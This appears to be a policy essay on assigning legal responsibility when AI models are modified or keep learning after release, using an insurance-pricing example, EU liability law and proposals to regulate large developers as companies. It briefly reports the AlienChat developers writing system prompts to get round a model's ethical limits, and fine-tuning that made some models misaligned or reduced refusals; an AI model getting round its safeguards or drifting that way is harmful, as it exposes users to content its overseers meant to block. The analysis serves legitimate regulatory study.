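Buytaert would allow a release to be blocked only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, but he thought one eventually would.

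Buytaert openly supports open weights, and his worry about restrictions is reasonable. If only the largest companies can satisfy the rules, other organisations may come to depend on a few suppliers whose models they can't inspect. A ban in one country may also achieve little if people can download an equally capable model from another.

The test still has two problems. The first is that each new release changes what people already have, so a series of slightly more capable models could each pass, even if governments would have blocked the last one had it come first. Comparing each model with a fixed reference point would prevent this, as it does for slow drift in the insurance tool.

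It also requires clear evidence before an irreversible decision. The developer would need to test versions that skilled outsiders had deliberately tried to make dangerous, because other people can modify whatever it releases. If the results were uncertain, the developer could offer the model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. It could still withdraw the model during that time, and a delay harms openness less than a ban.

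## Who should carry the duty when several parties have changed the weights?

Giving each party a duty over the part of a product it controls is easier when those parts are separate, but several parties may have changed the same weights in a learning model. Wilf-Townsend describes a case much like the insurance tool. A developer takes effective precautions to stop its general model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the tool, and the model learns from that use until it illegally discriminates against clients, though the agent didn't intend this.

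The party that should have prevented the discrimination need not be the one that should compensate the clients. A duty to test belongs with whoever can find and fix the problem. A duty to pay also has to fall on someone with money, so any rule on use is weak when users can't pay.

### Three candidates

The insurance agent is most directly connected to the harm, because the model didn't discriminate until the agent's use changed it. Liability would also give agents, or the insurers they work for, a reason to correct the tool carefully. But an agent can't inspect the weights, and may not know that the corrections train the model.

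The original developer understands the model best. It might have been able to make its precautions harder to undo, and could spread the cost of that research over all its customers. But its precautions worked when it released the model, and it may never have heard of the software company. If it had to pay for all later harm, it might forbid all retraining, even when it is useful.

The software company chose to adapt the model for an industry with a known risk of discrimination, and it earns money from doing so. However, it may be a small firm that only partly understands the base model, and it didn't supply the biased corrections.

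Wilf-Townsend doesn't choose between them. For the nightly-trained pricing tool, it helps to compare what each party can find out with what it can stop:

| Party | What it can find out | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | How the model tends to react to further training | The release of the weights, but little after that |
| Software firm | How each new adapter performs | Any nightly update |
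| Insurer | What it charged, and how its underwriters correct the tool | Careless corrections, and the use of the tool |

The software firm should carry the duty to test, because it handles every new version before the insurer uses it to price any applicant. The insurer should still answer for its prices. This division depends on the software firm seeing each new version, which it might not if each adapter trained itself on the insurer's own computers.

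### Knowledge and control

Wilf-Townsend argues more generally that AI laboratories are currently an ideal target for regulation because they understand advanced models best and create their abilities and safeguards. If models learn from use, users will be able to change them in lasting ways without knowing how to test the result. Control would then pass from a few experts to many people with less skill, and it would be harder to hold developers liable for what the models become.

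The claim is only partly right, because users control what experience the model gets, but someone else usually controls how it learns from that experience. For instance, programmers' reactions change the weights of Cursor's coding model, but when the model learned a bad habit, only Cursor's engineers could change the scoring. As long as a provider runs the training, the same party can have both knowledge and control.

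The two would separate if a model learned on a user's own computer, or updated itself after every conversation without anyone checking the result. Wilf-Townsend leaves open whether AI companies, users or firms in between will run such models.

A regulator could examine each user's version of a model, or the ways in which developers allow their models to change. Monitoring individual versions raises privacy problems, since a version may reveal what its user taught it. When a provider runs the training, rules on the learning process seem better because they put the duty on the provider, who can fulfil it.

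Responsibility is easier to assign when the change is deliberate. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding a user responsible for intentionally modifying a model to do something illegal. It is less clear how responsible the developer should be for building a model that someone could modify in that way.

### When to regulate the firms that modify models

Many parties modify AI models. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with the risks of modification.

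A regulator could put duties directly on modifiers. It could then act against a firm that had made a model dangerous, and honest firms would know what to do. Even a simple register would show the regulator who was changing what. But the cost would fall hardest on small firms, and a modifier that can use a model only through its developer's service may not have enough access to test it properly.

A regulator could instead make the original developer guard against risky modifications. For example, the developer might have to:

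- test how easily others could make its model dangerous
- monitor fine-tuning on its own service and cut off customers who break the rules
- run extra checks before allowing anyone to fine-tune with more than 10 per cent of the original training compute
- leave a safety margin for the changes it expects customers to make

Many developers already do some of the things on this list, but much of it is impractical for open-weight models. A cautious developer might also ban harmless changes or store customers' chats for long periods. Another could set up a subsidiary to do training that the main company isn't allowed to do.

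The third option is to rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people who carelessly cause harm must compensate the victims. This needs little or no new legislation and can deal with harms nobody foresaw. But victims often can't find out what a developer did, and courts develop the law slowly.

Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and require original developers to consider likely modifications when they assess risk. They would put duties on modifiers only if these measures left them able to raise risks to an unacceptable level. They sketch a test for who would then be covered:

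1. Does the law already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Has the modifier knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards? If so, the law covers the modifier.
3. If it hasn't, does it have another reason to believe that its changes may have created an unacceptable risk? Reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, or a large amount of training compute.

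A modifier covered by this test would have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against the risk. It could show this by demonstrating that the original developer's *safety case* (the structured argument and evidence that the model is safe enough) still holds after its changes.

This improves on a compute threshold alone, because someone can strip out safeguards with very little computing. It works less well for accidents. Fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally reduce refusals, and a firm that never tests its model may have no particular reason to believe that this has happened. A regulator could close this gap by judging the firm on what a standard test would have shown. Otherwise the firm has an incentive not to test, as it would under Hacker and Holweg's review of modifications.

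The compute criterion also depends heavily on which models the law covers. Williams and colleagues suggest that the threshold for modifiers might start as high as 10 per cent of the threshold for original models. If a law covered models above 10^25 operations, the insurance firm's base model would be too small, and the firm would have no duties under this test. If it covered models above 10^23, the threshold for modifiers would be 10^22, and the firm's 200 adapters would reach it in about four months.

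This test is mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Clients who have paid unfair premiums need a different remedy.

### Liability for a product that changes after sale

The EU's Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products, even if the victim can't show that the manufacturer was careless. The EU revised it in 2024 to cover software, including AI, and member states have until December 2026 to write the new version into national law. As Hacker and Holweg explain it, the directive deals with later changes as follows:

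| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| A firm substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it | The firm becomes a manufacturer too |
| The defect is in a part that the new manufacturer didn't change | The new manufacturer isn't liable for it |
| A substantial modification within the manufacturer's own control causes the defect | The manufacturer is liable, even if it made the change after the sale |
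| Someone substantially modifies the product | The time limit for claims starts again |

A recital extends these principles to software updates and to AI systems that keep learning, so a company that controls how its product learns can't escape liability just by showing that the product was safe on the day of sale. This rule suits learning models because liability depends on who controls the changes rather than on when the weights were last fixed.

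The directive refers to product safety law for what counts as a substantial modification. Under the EU's general rules for consumer products, this depends on whether the change was foreseen in the original risk assessment, whether it altered the hazard or increased the risk, and whether someone other than the end user made it. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should apply to AI instead, because it is more specific. The choice could matter for products that learn from use at home. Under the general rules, a manufacturer might argue that the end user had changed the model by using it, but the AI Act's definition has no exception for end users.

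They also want the two laws to match, so that a company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. A company that modifies a model would then have to determine its status only once, and courts and regulators would be less likely to disagree about it.

The match is only as good as the test for becoming a provider. Hacker and Holweg have in mind their own test, which looks at consequences as well as compute. If courts used the Commission's one-third rule instead, hardly any modifier of a general-purpose model would become a manufacturer by this route, even though a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model give dangerous advice. (A firm that sells its own product built on the model would presumably still be the manufacturer of that product.)

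The two laws also have different purposes. Under the AI Act, a change isn't substantial if the provider planned it and had it assessed in advance. That makes sense for deciding whether to repeat the assessment, but someone injured by a planned update needs compensation just as much as someone injured by an unplanned one. Courts should therefore use the match between the two laws to treat more companies as manufacturers, and not to excuse a company that planned its updates.

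### Discrimination and the problem of proof

The directive wouldn't help the clients in Wilf-Townsend's case. It covers death and injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of consumers' data, but not discrimination.

European discrimination law may help them more. According to Hacker and Holweg, liability there is strict, so the clients don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Each party that contributed significantly to the discrimination can be liable for the full amount. To keep the chain of liable parties from becoming absurdly long, Hacker and Holweg would hold the original developer of a substantially modified model liable only if the unmodified model produces the same or very similar discrimination. On that view, the developer in Wilf-Townsend's case, whose precautions worked, would owe nothing, but the software company and the insurer could still be liable.

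For most harms outside the directive, such as defamation, national tort law usually requires the victim to prove fault, which may be impossible when several companies have worked on a model. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make proving fault easier, but withdrew it.

A company may also become liable by ignoring a complaint. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had a duty to act once it knew about defamatory suggestions from its autocomplete feature. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to treat language models similarly, and to hold firms that fine-tune models to the same standard. If an insurer reported biased quotes to the software firm, the firm could hardly leave the adapter in service, and it would also need to check that the next night's training didn't bring the bias back.

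### Keeping the base model to trace a fault

Hacker and Holweg suggest dividing liability between a developer and a modifier by keeping an unmodified copy of the base model and giving both versions the same test. The modifier is responsible if only the modified version produces the harmful output, and the developer is responsible if the original produces it in a statistically significant number of cases. Both may be liable if the modifier has made an existing problem worse.

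One example is a chatbot that assesses whether people qualify for car insurance. If the original model already discriminates, a modifier or user who has compensated a customer could recover the money from the original developer. If the discrimination appears only after fine-tuning, the fault must lie in the fine-tuning data.

A model that keeps learning needs more than two copies. Suppose the firm behind the life insurance tool tests three versions of one insurer's model on the same 1,000 past applicants, half of them women:

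| Version | Latest change | Gap between women's and men's average overcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Original developer's training | 0.2 percentage points |
| Launch version | Software firm's fine-tuning | 0.3 points |
| After six months | Nightly training on the insurer's corrections | 3.1 points |

The measurement error is about 0.7 points either way, so the first two gaps could be chance, but the third could not. The problem arose during the nightly training. If the firm has kept the corrections, it can go back to the launch version and repeat the six months of training without one underwriter's corrections, then do the same for the next underwriter. Each repetition takes about as much computing as one ordinary night's training of all 200 adapters.

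Even this test wouldn't settle who should pay. It might show that one underwriter's corrections caused the gap, but the firm let the adapter learn from them and then deployed it. Joint liability fits such a case well, and the contract between the firm and the insurer can then divide the cost.

The comparison can also mislead. The base model may be so bad at pricing insurance that its errors hide any bias. More seriously, a weakness in the base model may appear only after further training. Training on insecure code, for example, made some models misaligned but not others. Each of the original models might have passed the test, and an investigator would then blame only the fine-tuning, although the choice of base model clearly mattered. The investigator could check for this by training a different base model on the same data.

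Hacker and Holweg propose a register of modified models and a voluntary repository where developers could deposit reference copies of their models, which range from a few gigabytes to several terabytes. A new law could presume that a developer that hadn't deposited a copy was at fault unless it proved otherwise, which it could do by showing its evidence in confidence to a neutral third party.

A collection of valuable secret models would attract thieves, so the repository would need very good security. For nightly updates, the firm would need to deposit only a *cryptographic hash* of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a year's 73,000 versions would take up about 2.3 megabytes. The firm would keep the adapters, and a court could use the hashes to check that it had handed over the right one.

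### Giving the weights to the business that uses them

A simpler answer is to give one company both knowledge of the model and control over it. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) proposed requiring developers that sell a model for a high-risk use, such as hiring or finance, to hand over the model itself, with documents on its data and training. The business receiving it would then take full responsibility for the results, and regulators would have only one company to deal with.

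Engler's main reason is that a business can test a model more thoroughly if it holds the weights. A business that uses the model through the developer's service can see only its inputs and outputs, and may have to pay for each test question. With the weights, it can test the model as often as it likes, examine its internal parts and remove some of them. It can also keep using the version it tested, because the developer can't replace it.

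For the pricing tool, a copy of the base model would take up about 140 gigabytes and each adapter about 0.56, so the software firm could easily send both to each insurer. An insurer could accept a new adapter once a quarter, after its actuaries had tested it. The insurer would lose some of the benefit of nightly learning but would know which version had set every price.

But a business that holds the weights may not have the skill to examine them. A large insurer could hire specialists, but a small one would probably rely on the software firm's tests anyway. Making the business fully responsible would also let the developer off too lightly if it had hidden a fault or misdescribed its training data.

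Developers also object to sharing copies of their models, because they charge for continued access and want to protect their intellectual property. Engler thinks the stakes in high-risk uses outweigh these concerns. The risk of theft is a stronger objection for the most capable models. The EU requires their providers to protect the weights, which would be much harder if hundreds of banks and hospitals had copies. Engler also concedes that sharing copies would probably make deliberate misuse, such as fake pornography and disinformation, slightly worse.

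The AI Act as adopted requires developers to give documentation, but not the weights, to the firms that build on their models. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could keep the weights but promise not to change a version that a customer uses for high-risk work. The customer could also have the right to run as many tests as it needs at a fixed price.

### Who answered for AlienChat

In the AlienChat case, a Shanghai court convicted the companion chatbot's two developers for what they had built around a model they hadn't modified. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that they had connected the app to language models from outside China in 2023 without a security assessment or registration.

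AlienChat's developers wrote system prompts to get round the model's ethical limits, and promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the users who created them. When they were arrested, the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid. In a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, 3,618 (about 29 per cent) were obscene, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

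The appeal court adjourned the case in January 2026 to get expert opinions on the technology, and ruled on 3 December. It changed the offence from producing obscene material for profit to producing and disseminating it, but left the sentences at four years and 18 months, according to the Yangtse Evening Post report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (扬子晚报, 2026). The judgment is final, according to the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (刘, 2026).

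The AlienChat case supports the idea that each party should be responsible for what it controlled, whether or not it changed the weights. But AlienChat's developers acted deliberately, so the case offers little guidance on how to treat an insurance agent who changes a model by accident.

A Chinese copyright case is closer to that problem, because users did change the weights by training adapters that infringed the rights in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In December 2024, an appeal court in Hangzhou held the platform partly responsible because it should have known about the training and hadn't taken effective steps to stop it. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* reports that the platform had to pay only 30,000 yuan. The court's reasoning would also apply to a software firm that lets insurers' corrections train its adapters without checking the results.

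### Regulating the largest developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the largest developers as companies, whatever happens to a particular model. They compare AI with drugs and banking. Regulators approve each drug because the manufacturer's later actions usually can't make it more dangerous once it is on the market. Regulators supervise banks as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A model that its developer keeps changing is more like the bank's product.

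The $1 billion threshold in their sample law applies to what a firm spent in the previous calendar year or plans to spend in the current one. Legislators could choose a different sum or count only spending on computing. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States develop AI at this level. Spending is easier for a regulator to follow than the technical details of each model.

Another advantage of a spending trigger is that a developer can't change its spending by skipping a test. If a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid it by not testing for those abilities.

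Ball and Ramakrishnan don't commit themselves to particular duties, but describe a range:

- **Disclosure:** The company reports regularly on its riskiest activities as well as on its models.
- **Internal controls:** It adopts procedures for managing risk, appoints a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and brings in independent auditors for the riskiest decisions.
- **Close supervision:** The government licenses the company, inspects it continuously and vets its staff, as it does with nuclear power stations.

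They favour at least some disclosure. Besides its regular reports, a company might have to disclose any major decision likely to add substantial abilities or risks, whether it calls the change a new model, an update or a new way of training. It might also have to publish a current description of how each of its public models should behave, though one document could cover all the models.

Company rules can also cover dangers that have little to do with any one model's weights and that a duty starting at release would miss. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or let a disloyal employee sabotage its safety systems. It might also use a powerful model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, without releasing it.

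### Changes that the company doesn't make

Wilf-Townsend objects that rules on a company's conduct during development may come too late if models change significantly after release. This is a good objection to a law that stops at release, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed disclosure duty also covers models that the company is storing or deploying, including changes to existing ones. If OpenAI or Cursor retrains a model on its users' reactions, the retraining is still company conduct.

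The objection is much stronger once the weights leave the company. The developer of an open-weight model may not know what others have done to it, so it can't report their changes. The software firm in the insurance example spends far less than $1 billion on AI research, as do most others that modify models. Goemans and colleagues agree that company rules work poorly for open weights and for projects with no clear organisation in charge.

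Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. They reply that the leading companies would still create risks that someone would need to investigate. If only a few other firms built the dangerous models, legislators could write separate rules for those firms. If many did, governments might have to restrict who could possess such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They admit they don't have a very good answer, but are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI.

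Under Williams and colleagues' proposal, a large developer could be required, before releasing a model's weights, to test what others might turn the model into. The testing would use the company's knowledge while it still controls the weights. This fills part of the gap, but it wouldn't cover smaller developers or modifications that nobody had thought to try.

A company might also try to escape by splitting its research between subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be fairly easy to prevent, because the law can already treat related companies as one and because so few firms are involved that an attempt would be obvious.

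Goemans and colleagues also warn that licences could protect established companies from competition and that internal controls could become a formality. A high spending threshold exempts start-ups, but it doesn't stop a large company from writing a procedure and ignoring it. Independent audits would help if the auditors could examine decisions about updates, including those that staff had objected to. Goemans and colleagues therefore regard company rules as a foundation for other measures, such as rules on particular systems.

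### How far existing laws already do this

Current laws on advanced AI mostly combine the two approaches. They use a model's training compute to decide whom to regulate, then place some duties on the company as a whole.

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that regulates the company as well as the model. A company comes under the law by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, but the largest developers must then publish a safety framework that covers the whole company. California also protects whistleblowers, a measure that Goemans and colleagues say doesn't depend on a model's properties. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

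The EU is closer to regulating models, because its strictest duties depend on a particular model's systemic risk. But for a company with only one model that poses systemic risk, the six-monthly reports under the Code of Practice are much like regular reporting by the company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider regulating companies based on the models they train a sensible intermediate step, but this approach still has the problems of counting compute. California's law wouldn't cover a company that spent $2 billion a year on many smaller models that work together but never trained one with 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover that company.

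None of these company duties would apply to the software firm in Wilf-Townsend's case. The firm's duty to test its tool would have to come from rules on high-risk systems, and the clients' compensation from discrimination law.
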